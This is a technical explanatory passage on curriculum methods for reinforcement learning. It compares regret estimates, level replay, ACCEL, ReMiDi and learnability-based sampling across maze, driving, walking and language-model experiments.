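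In the simple case of a one-step task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a value network that correctly predicts the pass rate p has an error of 1 − p after a success and −p after a failure. The positive value loss therefore averages p(1 − p), which is learnability, and the original score averages twice that. MaxMC equals 1 − p, the true regret, after the learner's first success. Real value networks are less accurate, and Rutherford and colleagues later found that in practice these estimates track the success rate.

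### Levels with no solution

Replay methods have no antagonist to show whether a level has a solution, so they depend on the learner's record and its predictions.

MaxMC protects better against sealed mazes. In Jiang and colleagues' mazes, an agent that never reaches the goal earns exactly zero, so on a sealed maze R_max stays at zero and the score can be positive only if the network predicts a negative return. Positive value loss is also zero on a sealed maze if γ and λ are both 1 and the network predicts a return of zero or more, because the agent's return cannot exceed that prediction.

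The original score does not protect against impossible levels at first. An agent that sees only a small patch of the maze may be unable to tell that the goal is sealed off. If the network predicts a return of 0.3 and the agent receives zero, the error is large and the level gets a high priority for replay. That priority falls only when the network learns to predict a return near zero there.

Positive value loss has a subtler weakness, because γ and λ are below 1 in practice (0.995 and 0.95 in the maze experiments). Suppose an agent in a sealed maze turns into a promising corridor and its predicted value jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, stays there for 20 steps, then drops to zero at a dead end. When A_t is computed at the moment of the jump, the later drop is weighted by only about a third. A_t is therefore about +0.2, and the maze gets a positive score even though it has no solution.

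The storage rules also let in some impossible levels. Until the store is full, the program adds every new level regardless of its score. After that, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability, but only if the new level's score is higher. In the maze experiments, the store held 4,000 levels and the staleness weight was 0.3, so about three replays in ten ignored the scores. A sealed maze that entered early could be replayed several times before a higher-scoring level replaced it.

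Rewards for partial progress make all three scores less reliable. On a walking course with an uncrossable gap, for example, results still vary between attempts, and each good attempt produces positive errors and may raise R_max. The walker may learn something useful on the way to the gap, but the score does not show that the course cannot be finished.

As in PAIRED, the protection also excludes some solvable levels. The learner gets a single attempt at a new level before the program keeps or discards it. The learner fails task B from the first section 98% of the time, so the program will usually discard that level despite its high regret.

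### Results in mazes and on Formula One circuits

Jiang and colleagues compared both versions of replay on the 25-block mazes and the driving task in which PAIRED had done badly. Both versions used the same regret estimate in each task, MaxMC in the mazes and positive value loss in driving, so the comparison isolates the effect of not training on random levels.

| Training method | Average return on eight test mazes | Average return on 20 circuits |
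|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| Replay, also training on new levels | 0.5 | 408 |
| Replay, training on stored levels only | 0.6 | 534 |

In driving, the robust version clearly beat the original, scoring 31% higher over ten runs with half as many updates. In the mazes, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. When Jiang and colleagues gave the robust version twice as many steps, so that both made the same number of updates, its average rose to 0.7 and its advantage became statistically significant.

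The random generator produced mazes of the same average difficulty throughout, but curation selected mazes with increasingly long solution paths for replay. The agents learned roughly to follow the right-hand wall, a strategy that works in many mazes.

The driving agents trained with robust replay also beat AttentionAgent on average return. AttentionAgent, an earlier system with a more elaborate network, averaged 477 across the 20 circuits after training for 8.2 billion steps, compared with about 40 million for the replay agents. It did better on 10 of the circuits, but very poor results on some of the others lowered its average. On the American circuit, for example, its return was −192, while the replay agents scored 381. The replay agents' lowest average on any circuit was 228. Minimax regret should favour this kind of result, although the AttentionAgent figures come from a single trained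 agent.

Robust replay can only find levels that its random generator produces. In a small maze with 25 blocks, the generator produces useful levels often enough. Useful levels are rarer in simulators with more settings, and a learner that keeps improving needs levels that are rarer still. Finding one good maze also doesn't help the method make another.

### ACCEL: editing the levels that score well

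*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* addresses this with Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL). It keeps the store and the rule of training only on replayed levels, and adds a way of making new levels out of old ones:

1. The generator starts with very simple levels, such as mazes without any inner walls.
2. The program picks a high-scoring level from the store, and the learner trains on it.
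3. The program makes a few random changes to that level.
4. The learner plays the changed level without training on it.
5. The program scores both levels by positive value loss, and the changed level enters the store if its score is high enough.

In the mazes, the program makes five edits at a time, each of which can add a block, remove one or move the goal. An edited level can later be edited again, so complexity builds up over many rounds of editing. The program also still draws some new levels from the generator, in about one in five episodes for the mazes and one in ten for a walking robot.

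POET had evolved its obstacle courses in a similar way. ACCEL uses estimated regret in place of POET's hand-set limits on the return. It also trains one agent for all levels, whereas POET pairs each course with its own agent.

ACCEL assumes that regret varies smoothly, so that a small change to a high-regret level produces another level with similar regret. This seems reasonable in walking tasks, where an edit makes a gap slightly wider or a stump slightly taller. It often fails in mazes, because one block in a corridor can seal off the goal and reduce the regret to zero. In step 4, the learner tries each changed level before it can be stored, so a bad edit usually wastes only one attempt, unless the score is misleading in one of the ways described above. Edits need to succeed only often enough for the method to beat random search.

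The paper traces one maze through its descendants to check that difficulty increases as the agent improves. Four copies of the agent, saved at different points in training, could all solve the 27th generation. By the 63rd, only the two copies saved latest achieved a high return. Edits also produced varied mazes. Three descendants of one maze looked similar from the starting position but required the agent to go in different directions.

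### Larger mazes and rough ground

On 12 test mazes, ACCEL agents succeeded in 90% of their attempts, compared with 71% for robust replay and 62% for training on random levels. These figures come from five training runs per method, and results varied a lot between runs. ACCEL did less well in later experiments by Mediratta and colleagues.

In a harder test, agents trained only on 15-by-15 grids had to solve 51-by-51 mazes. An episode could last more than 5,000 steps, compared with 250 in training. ACCEL agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and robust replay agents in 25%, while agents trained with the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which solves mazes of this type at any size if the agent can keep doing it for long enough. On 101-by-101 mazes, ACCEL agents succeeded in 8% of attempts, and agents trained with replay and random training in 4%.

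The walking experiments used BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot from POET, with eight settings for the height of stumps and stairs, the width of gaps and the roughness of the ground. On a scale where a return of 300 counts as optimal, ACCEL averaged close to 75% over the middle half of the results, almost three times the figure for robust replay. The plain averages over six test courses are 203 for ACCEL and 103 for robust replay, about a twofold advantage.

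On the standard hard course, ACCEL's agent averaged 236. An identical agent trained on that course alone for a billion steps scored 239. ACCEL's agent therefore did about as well as the specialist while also being prepared for other terrain, though neither reached 300, the score that counts as solving the course.

### Which parts of ACCEL matter

Unlike robust replay, ACCEL edits levels and starts from simple ones. The paper includes tests of editing with and without the simple start.

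| Method | Test mazes solved | Average BipedalWalker return |
|---|---|---|
| Robust replay of random levels | 71% | 103 |
| With editing | 88% | 141 |
| With editing and a simple start | 90% | 203 |

Editing accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the mazes, but in BipedalWalker, where most random courses are far too hard for a beginner, the simple start contributes more than editing. A simple start requires the designer to know what a simple level looks like, which is obvious for a maze but not for every simulator. The paper gives hide-and-seek as an example where levels that are easy for the agent may be complicated to design.

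Editing also gives the program more levels to score, which might have helped by itself. One test replaced the edited levels with the same number of new random ones. After 10,000 updates, this version solved 58% of test mazes, compared with 79% for full ACCEL, so the benefit comes from building on good levels. A third version trained a network to choose the edits that would raise the score most. It solved 74%, no better than ACCEL's random edits, and again required the extra work of training a generator.

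Editing can make the store less varied. In a small test on grids with lava, one version had a store of 4,000 levels and drew no fresh ones, while another had a store of 10,000 and drew fresh levels 10% of the time. In the first version, more of the highest-scoring levels descended from just ten ancestors, and the agent did worse on the test grids. The paper tested no method that rewards variety directly, but suggests that larger simulators will probably need one.

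### The comparison with POET

The ACCEL paper's introduction says that ACCEL used less than 0.05% of POET's training experience, while its results section says less than 0.5%. The settings that Wang and colleagues report for POET support the larger figure. A POET run lasted up to 25,200 rounds with 20 active courses. Each round tried 512 variants of the walker on every course, for up to 2,000 steps each. That is at most about 516 billion steps, excluding attempts to move walkers between courses. ACCEL used 2.07 billion steps, or 0.4% of that total. Its share would be higher if many of POET's walkers fell early. It would also be higher for the ACCEL runs compared directly with POET, which were two-thirds longer.

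The saving is large either way, but the two methods produced different kinds of agent. Each POET walker specialises in one course. The ACCEL paper tested its agents on six of the hardest combinations of settings that POET had solved, drawing a new course for every attempt. Average success rates ranged from 0% to 12%, and nine of the ten trained agents solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. On a wider sample of courses that met POET's thresholds for extreme difficulty, ACCEL agents succeeded 12% of the time and robust replay agents 1%.

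## Where regret and its estimates mislead

Regret can mislead a generator in three ways. The estimates researchers use may not track regret. Even exact regret can stay high on tasks where the learner has nothing left to learn, because the learner lacks information it would need to do better. And regret is highest on solvable tasks that the learner never solves, which give it no successes to learn from. Better estimates would fix only the first problem and might make the other two more common.

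### What the estimates track

In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues tested the estimates in JaxNav, a simulator where a wheeled robot must reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses only nearby obstacles, its own speed and the direction of the goal. They took their best agent trained by level replay with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, with equal numbers in ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. The agent played the levels again, and the researchers compared each level's average score with the agent's success rate on it.

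Both estimates rose with the success rate, with linear correlations of 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for positive value loss. True regret should have a clearly negative correlation, because it shrinks as the learner succeeds more often. Its correlation would be about −0.5 even if every level in the lowest band were impossible and so had no regret. The original replay score, which treats good and bad surprises alike, had a correlation of 0.07.

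These figures cannot show whether a score tracks learnability, because learnability rises and then falls as the success rate increases. In a sample spread this evenly, even learnability would have a correlation of about zero with the success rate. Rutherford and colleagues plotted the scores against learnability and found no correlation for MaxMC. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but so noisily that levels the agent had already mastered got high priority alongside half-solved ones.

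They hypothesize that the value network predicts poorly. A robot that sees only its surroundings gets little information about how hard the rest of the level is, so the network cannot predict well how an attempt will end. For example, suppose that in the one-step task from the previous section, where success gives a reward of 1, the network cannot distinguish levels and predicts 0.7 on all of them. Each success then exceeds the prediction by 0.3, so positive value loss averages 0.3p, which is highest on levels the learner always solves. The table compares this network with an accurate one, taking R_max in MaxMC as the best of ten attempts.

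| Pass rate p | True regret | Positive value loss, accurate network | Positive value loss, constant 0.7 | MaxMC, accurate network | MaxMC, constant 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

If the value network predicts the same value everywhere, MaxMC depends only on whether the learner has ever solved the level. Real networks predict more accurately than this, but errors of the same kind would produce the pattern seen in JaxNav.

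The correlation test used one agent in one simulator. Rutherford and colleagues also examined the levels that replay and ACCEL stored during training, over three runs of each method. The agents' average success rate on these levels was between 84% and 97%. Average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25, and it was also very low among the 50 highest-scoring levels. The agents improved when the researchers kept the replay methods but ranked levels by learnability instead of MaxMC. This suggests that the problem is the score rather than the storing and replaying of levels.

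Other results suggest that a score can pick useful levels without estimating regret well. Monette and colleagues computed exact regret in grid mazes and saw no improvement when they used it in place of MaxMC for level replay. However, most methods already solve nearly all random mazes of this kind, so a better score has little room to help. *Beyond Discrete Environments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that regret-based methods generally outperformed traditional baselines in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

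### Attempts at better estimates

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) ranks levels by learnability and cites the JaxNav findings as the reason. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) still ranks them by positive prediction errors. Its agents practise inside a world model, a neural network that generates the frames of a video game, and they did better on unseen levels of the real game than agents trained with earlier methods.

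Their score sets each step's negative error to zero before adding the errors up, whereas positive value loss adds the errors first and then sets a negative total to zero. In the three-step example from the previous section, the failed attempt had errors of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.9. Its positive value loss is zero, but their score for it is 0.33, the same as the successful attempt would get. A rise in the prediction therefore adds to the score even if the attempt then fails, which makes the score depend even more on the value network.

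Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that positive value loss leaves out most of what regret contains. They split the regret of a single action into three parts: the error in the estimated value of the situation, the immediate reward lost by not taking the best action, and the difference in future value. Positive value loss covers only the first part. Future value also depends on how well the learner can predict what its actions will do, so they train a second network to predict the next observation and add its average error to the score:

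estimated regret = positive value loss + α × average prediction error

The method also prioritizes levels whose use in training was followed by lower estimated regret on the other replayed levels, a quantity called co-learnability. It is otherwise the same as ACCEL.

Averaged over five runs, agents solved 70% of 12 test mazes with both additions, 60% without the prediction error, and 50% without co-learnability. The uncertainty is large enough that it is unclear whether adding the prediction error helped. Raising the prediction error's weight α from 1 to 100 cut the share of mazes solved to 7%. Prediction error is therefore a poor guide when it dominates the score, since a level can be hard to predict without offering anything useful to learn.

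The walking robot gives clearer evidence that the old estimate favours easy levels. Cho and colleagues called a course challenging if at least two of its features, such as stump height and gap width, exceeded set limits. ACCEL's store contained no challenging courses at any of five checks, up to 20,000 updates. With the new score, 15% of stored courses were challenging after 10,000 updates. Average return on six test courses at that point was 90 with the new score, 78 with only the prediction error added, and 50 with ACCEL.

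Mead and colleagues attribute the bias to the estimates' reliance on results that are better than expected. Positive value loss counts only results better than the network predicted, but results on hard levels are usually worse. MaxMC needs at least one attempt with a high return, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. They propose replacing these estimates with maximised negative advantage, which counts results that are worse than predicted.

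The score is the highest value predicted at any point in an attempt, counting the reward already collected, minus the return the learner got. If the network is accurate and the level has no random events, the best possible return is at least as high as that prediction. In the failed three-step attempt, the predictions were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the return was zero. With γ and λ both 1, the score is 0.9, whereas positive value loss was zero. For the successful attempt, which earned 0.8, the new score is 0.1.

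The one-step task shows why this might cope better with poor predictions. If the network always predicts 0.7, a failure scores 0.7 and a success scores zero, so the average is 0.7(1 − p). This average ranks levels in the same order as true regret, whereas positive value loss ranks them in the opposite order. If the network is accurate, the average is p(1 − p), the same as for positive value loss.

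An overconfident network could also give an impossible level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero on any level that the learner has never solved. In ordinary mazes, over eight runs per method, the new score improved both level replay and ACCEL. In mazes that require a key, level replay did extremely poorly with either old estimate, but with the new score it had the best results of any replay method.

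### Regret that no learner can remove

The second problem remains even if the generator knows every level's exact regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with two T-shaped mazes. The learner walks up a corridor and must turn left or right. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the learner cannot tell which maze it is in. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for turning the wrong way.

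Suppose the learner turns left with probability q. When the goal is on the left, its average return is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is 2(1 − q). When the goal is on the right, its regret is 2q. The two regrets add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1. The learner minimizes its larger regret by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of 1.0 in both mazes. This regret is irreducible because removing it would require information the learner does not have.

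If the task set also includes many ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, regret on those mazes can never exceed 0.9. A generator that maximises regret will therefore choose the T-mazes, each half the time, and stop showing the ordinary ones. It will keep doing this because nothing the learner does can bring regret on this mix below 1.0. The learner may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes, although it could tell them apart from the T-mazes and would have improved by training on them.

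The result still satisfies the minimax regret objective. A learner that fails on every ordinary maze and one that solves them all both have a maximum regret of 1.0, so they are equally good under the objective. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It is consistent with the guarantee that Dennis and colleagues proved for PAIRED, because that guarantee assumes that one policy can succeed on every solvable level, and no policy can do so here.

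Neither the estimates nor learnability would avoid this problem. An accurate value network predicts a return of zero in the T-mazes, so at the start of an attempt MaxMC scores them 1 and an ordinary maze at most 0.9. If each attempt counts as a single step, positive value loss averages 0.5 on the T-mazes and at most 0.225 on an ordinary maze. The learner succeeds in the T-mazes half the time by luck, so their learnability is 0.25, the highest possible value. The counterpart for a language model is an ambiguous question whose intended answer it can only guess.

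### Solving the game in rounds

Beukman and colleagues proposed a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which also requires good behaviour on the levels that a regret maximiser would ignore. It works in rounds:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game and note which levels the generator uses.
2. Fix the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels. A situation here means the full sequence of observations and actions so far.
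3. Remove those levels and solve the regret game on the rest, changing the learner's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until the generator has used every level.

In the example, the first round locks in the coin toss in the T-mazes. The second round removes the T-mazes, so the generator produces ordinary mazes instead. These look different from the T-mazes from the start, so the learner is free to learn them.

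Beukman and colleagues proved that the final policy is still a minimax regret policy. A new round cannot change the learner's regret on levels from earlier rounds, because its behaviour there is fixed. It also cannot raise the largest regret on the remaining levels, because the learner can always keep its previous policy.

The fixed behaviour can limit what the learner achieves later. If an ordinary maze began with the same corridor as the T-mazes, the learner would have to keep tossing a coin at the junction. The objective therefore gives the lowest worst-case regret possible with the earlier behaviour fixed, which may be higher than if the learner were free to change it.

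The Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi) algorithm approximates these rounds with several stores of levels. It runs robust prioritized level replay on the first store for a fixed number of steps, then moves to the next. It excludes a level from a later store if the learner's whole attempt at that level could equally have happened on a level in an earlier store. All rounds train the same network, but only on the parts of each attempt that distinguish the level from earlier ones, so the network only approximately preserves its earlier behaviour.

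In theory, the method could need as many rounds as there are levels, but Beukman and colleagues ran a small number, such as four. A more serious limitation is that the program must know whether a sequence of observations and actions could occur on earlier levels. They could work this out exactly in their test environments, but it may be impractical elsewhere.

### Experiments with irreducible regret

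Beukman and colleagues gave the generator exact regret in all their experiments to isolate the second problem from the first. When the generator could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, robust replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi used T-mazes at first, then moved on to ordinary mazes, and its agents solved more of the test mazes.

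In another experiment, the generator could blank out everything the agent saw. Robust replay then trained agents almost entirely on these levels. ReMiDi again did better, but the replay agents still solved many test mazes, so training on levels with irreducible regret can still help.

In the lever game, one of 64 levers is correct and earns 1, while any other earns −1. The generator decides whether to show the learner which lever is correct. If it hides the answer, all rewards are ten times larger, to imitate a harder problem with a higher reward. Guessing then earns −9.7 on average, while the best possible return is 10, so the regret is 19.7 and training cannot reduce it. If the generator shows the answer, regret is at most 2.

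When the answer was hidden, robust replay and ReMiDi agents both found the correct lever about once in 64 attempts, which is the best possible rate. ReMiDi's agents always chose correctly when the answer was visible, but the replay agents failed because they had trained almost entirely on levels with a hidden answer. Both kinds of agent had achieved minimax regret, although the replay agents did no better than random guessing.

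The last experiment used Brax, a simulator of robot bodies. On some levels the robot had to walk forward while the generator distorted its movements. On others it had to guess which arbitrary action to perform, and the guess brought a large gain or loss and ended the attempt. The table shows each method's average return over ten runs for walking without distortion.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
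|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust replay with exact regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Replay of the levels with the lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The first two methods trained mainly on the guessing levels, so their robots had little practice at walking. For all four bodies, ReMiDi's advantage is much larger than the variation between runs.

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to contain irreducible regret, so the results do not show how common the problem is. They acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because irreducible regret does not arise when a single policy can do well on every level, and partly because imperfect regret estimates make the problem less severe.

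The standard mazes may illustrate the first reason. An agent with a limited view must sometimes guess at a junction there too, but it can turn back. With the usual reward and a limit of 250 steps, a wrong turn that wastes 20 steps reduces the reward by only 0.07, while failing on a short maze reduces it by about 0.9. Some irreducible regret exists, but it is too small to draw the generator away from mazes the learner cannot yet solve. Beukman and colleagues expect the problem to matter more as estimates improve and simulators become more complex.

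### Solvable tasks that the learner never solves

The third problem arises even when no information is hidden. The learner solves task B from the first section once in fifty attempts, so its regret there is 0.98. On a task that it solves once in 10,000 attempts, its regret is 0.9999. Exact regret therefore ranks the harder task higher, although the learner would need 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once. If reward comes only with success, the learner can learn almost nothing from its failures about what to do instead.

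Regret measures how much the learner could gain on a task, but not how likely the learner is to make any progress. Training on the highest-regret tasks may therefore never reach the equilibrium that the minimax regret guarantee requires. Beukman and colleagues cite 2021 work by Gur and colleagues that describes cases where a regret-maximising generator is rewarded for making tasks too hard to learn from.

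How much this matters seems to depend on the environment. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues found that ranking solvable levels by 1 − p worked as well as ranking them by learnability. This is probably because JaxNav also rewards the robot for moving closer to the goal, so the robot can learn from failed attempts. Their agents also solved more than 95% of random solvable levels by the end of training, which suggests few levels were far too hard for them.

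Rutherford and colleagues ran a similar comparison in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with about three million tasks, each with its own goal and rules for how objects interact. They used a score that approximates true regret but is zero for tasks the learner never solves. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. Since the score already excluded tasks with no successes, tasks with very few successes may have been enough to cause the poor result.

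Experiments by Monette and colleagues in 2025 provide stronger support for regret. They tested each agent on the solvable random mazes where it did worst, with ten runs per method. Their alternative to PAIRED's generator produced by far the most robust agents when it used exact regret, ahead of the same method with learnability. The method spreads training over many levels, so its learners also practised on easier mazes, which may have protected them from the third problem.

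In XLand-Minigrid, the same method did considerably better than earlier ones only when it used learnability. Exact regret was not available there, so Monette and colleagues compared learnability with positive value loss, an estimate of regret. The result is further evidence against that estimate, but it doesn't show how well exact regret would have done.

The usual estimates happen to give some protection against the third problem, because they seldom give a high rank to levels the learner never solves. An exact measure of regret would remove this protection and rank the hardest solvable levels first.

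Mead and colleagues' score excludes unsolved levels, which is a problem when a level requires a new skill. The score is zero for all mazes that need a key until the learner solves one by luck. Ranking by learnability has the same problem, and it also did poorly in the key mazes. Mead and colleagues suggest another reason for this, that learnability depends only on whether an attempt succeeded and not on what happened during it.

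Dynamic Environment Generation got better results by changing how the generator works. It builds each part of a maze only when the learner is about to see it, and rewards the generator for each part according to the learner's estimated regret there. The generator therefore gets many small rewards instead of one at the end. The method beat every replay method in the key mazes, and its lead grew when the training mazes were larger, but training took about four times as long.

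## Learnability: success rate times failure rate

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the learner's pass rate. On a solvable pass-or-fail task, regret is 1 − p, so learnability is regret multiplied by the pass rate, and it falls back towards zero on the hardest tasks. A program can estimate it by running repeated attempts and counting the successes, without an antagonist or value network.

### From a range of difficulty to a formula

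Before the formula was introduced, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) used the same idea in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained simulated robots to reach chosen positions, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. They concentrated training on "goals of intermediate difficulty", which the robot reached in 10% to 90% of attempts. Below 10%, successes would be too rare to learn from. Without the upper limit, the robot might keep practising a few goals it had already mastered. Results were much the same with any lower limit up to 25% and any upper limit above 75%.

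One neural network proposed goals, and a second learned to classify whether each goal was in the right range. The first network learned to produce goals that the second classified as in range. The program also reused some old goals so that the robot would not forget how to reach them.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that get several attempts at the same goal and improve between them. It measures difficulty only on the last few attempts, so early failures during exploration do not make a goal look hard.

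A range like this treats a goal reached 15% of the time and one reached 50% of the time as equally useful. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro et al., 2023) instead uses the continuous score p(p\* − p), where p\* is the highest success rate any policy could achieve on the task. Since p\* is usually unknown, the paper sets it to 1 in its experiments, which gives p(1 − p).

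Setting p\* to 1 can go wrong when success depends partly on luck. Suppose even a perfect policy would succeed at a task only 40% of the time. The original score peaks when the learner's success rate p is 0.2 and falls to zero when p reaches 0.4. But p(1 − p) keeps rising up to 0.4, so it is highest when the learner has nothing left to gain. Tzannetos and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut might work badly if every task had a p\* below 0.5.

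They also tested each half of the product separately, using one rule that favoured tasks with a high pass rate and another that favoured tasks with a low one. In PointMass, the learner steers a point through a gate to a goal, and in BasicKarel it gives commands that turn one grid pattern into another. The table shows the average reward after a million training steps.

| Tasks favoured | PointMass | BasicKarel |
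|---|---|---|
| High p(1 − p), with p measured by extra attempts | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| High p(1 − p), with p predicted by the value network | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Prioritized level replay | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| None (random choice) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| High p | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| High 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Favouring failures led to very poor results in both environments, and favouring successes did so in one. The top row's result is less impressive given that measuring the pass rates brought the total to 17 million simulator steps in PointMass and 34 million in BasicKarel. The next two methods did about equally well using only the million training steps.

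### Three reasons for the product

Rutherford and colleagues justify p(1 − p) in three ways. The first is that it roughly measures expected improvement, because p is the learner's chance of getting a success to learn from and 1 − p is how much its success rate could still improve.

The second is that p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance is zero when every attempt has the same result, and in that case GRPO learns nothing.

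The third is a derivation from a simple model of learning. Tzannetos and colleagues supplied the version that Rutherford and colleagues cite, but a policy with a single adjustable number x shows the main point. Suppose it succeeds with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is an S-shaped curve, flat near 0 and 1 and steepest in the middle. Its slope is

dp/dx = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))²

Since 1 − p = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)), the slope equals p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. A gradient step with learning rate η changes x by ηp(1 − p), so the policy changes most on a task it solves half the time.

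The resulting gain in the success rate is about η[p(1 − p)]², because the change in x is multiplied by the slope again. Both the change in x and the gain in the success rate are largest at p = 0.5, but the gain falls faster away from that point. At p = 0.1, the change in x is 36% of its maximum, while the gain is only 13% of its maximum.

Tzannetos and colleagues measured progress by how far the learner's parameters move towards their ideal values. For a simple learner choosing between two actions, they proved that the expected progress is 2ηp(1 − p/p\*), which is 2ηp(1 − p) if p\* is 1. They assumed that practising one task does not affect any other. A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so practising one can help or harm the others, an effect the formula leaves out.

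*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general result for language models. Under some statistical assumptions, the improvement from one small training step is at most proportional to learnability times a second factor, which measures how sensitive the model's answers are to its parameters. Because this is only an upper limit, it implies that questions with very low learnability cannot help much, but not that questions with high learnability will.

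### Sampling For Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues turned the score into a training method, Sampling For Learnability. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. The program generates 5,000 random levels.
2. The learner plays each level for 2,000 steps without training, and the program records its success rate.
3. The program keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
4. The learner trains for 50 updates, each on 256 levels. Half come from the stored levels and half are new random ones.
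5. The program replaces the stored levels by returning to step 1.

Most random levels were of little use. The learner solved a typical one 99% of the time, and their average learnability was 0.01. The selected levels averaged 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25, and the learner solved them 59% of the time.

After tuning, the method mixed in no new random levels in three of the four test domains. In JaxNav, the robot navigation simulator from the previous section, it worked better with a small store of 100 levels. Waiting longer before replacing the stored levels made the results worse.

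The extra attempts take relatively little time because these simulators can run up to 25,000 levels in parallel and the program skips the compute-heavy step of calculating gradients. A JaxNav run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for robust prioritized level replay. With four robots, a run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL.

### Results on each learner's worst levels

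Unsupervised environment design is meant to produce learners without serious weaknesses, but researchers had usually tested them on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and had each trained learner attempt every level ten times. They then retested each learner on the levels where it did worst, such as its worst 1%. The average success rate on the retest is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance.

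The second test is necessary because a learner can do badly on some levels by chance. A learner that solves a level half the time will fail every attempt in about one of every thousand runs of ten attempts, so using the first test's results would make it seem weaker than it is.

Rutherford and colleagues compared their method with random levels, prioritized level replay and, where possible, ACCEL.

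- **JaxNav with one robot:** All methods had similar average success over the full set of levels, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst ones. Only the ranking of solvable levels by 1 − p, described earlier, matched it.
- **JaxNav with four robots:** The program added up p(1 − p) for the individual robots. The method beat all the others on random levels and on hand-designed ones. This comparison gave each method the same number of updates, so Sampling For Learnability had more computing time.
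- **Minigrid:** In these standard grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed levels, but Sampling For Learnability was clearly better on the worst random ones. With half as many walls, the methods were very similar.
- **XLand-Minigrid:** The method beat random levels and level replay on both the worst tasks and the average return, with computing time matched to level replay. ACCEL could not take part because the tasks came from a fixed database.

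More careful tuning does not explain these results. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues used 60 tuning runs for their own method, compared with 90 for level replay and 270 for ACCEL.

A score that is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and constant in between worked less well than p(1 − p), but still beat the earlier methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding levels that the learner always or never solves, and less from the exact formula. Among scores that peak at a particular success rate, the best in JaxNav peaked at 0.6 rather than 0.5, and one that peaked at 0.99 did poorly.

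### Limits of the method

The formula applies only when each attempt either succeeds or fails, so it doesn't suit a driving task where an agent might cover anything from a tenth of the track to all of it. Monette and colleagues found that the variance of the returns, an obvious replacement, can be high on levels where agents do very badly. They combined the standard deviation of the returns with a bell-shaped weighting intended to favour levels of intermediate difficulty. This version gave the best results in their tests on Craftax, a survival game.

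Rutherford and colleagues also restricted their method to environments without random events, which avoids the problem of luck described above.

In a slower simulator, playing thousands of levels just to score them could take longer than the training itself. The method also depends on its random generator to produce useful levels, as robust replay does.

### How much a group of answers teaches

For a language model trained with GRPO, the attempts that measure a question's pass rate can also serve as training data. The share of groups of G answers that are useful, meaning neither all right nor all wrong, is

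1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of two attempts, the probability of getting both a success and a failure is 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability. For groups of eight, it is 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.57 at p = 0.1 and 0.08 at p = 0.01.

The useful groups do not all have the same effect. Bay and Yearick showed that if k of the G answers are right, the GRPO update is a direction multiplied by a length. The direction leads away from the wrong answers and towards the right ones. The length is the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

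σ = √(k(G − k))/G

With eight answers, σ is 0.5 if four are right and 0.33 if one is.

The length is σ because GRPO divides the advantages by this standard deviation. Without that division, it would be σ². *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced *Dr. GRPO*, a variant that omits the division. In very large groups, k/G is close to p, so σ² is close to p(1 − p) and σ is close to √(p(1 − p)). The division therefore weakens the preference for questions that the model solves half the time. The table compares average update sizes for the one-parameter policy, as a percentage of the size at p = 0.5.

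| Pass rate p | Useful groups of eight | Without division | With division, groups of eight | With division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 36% | 45% | 60% |
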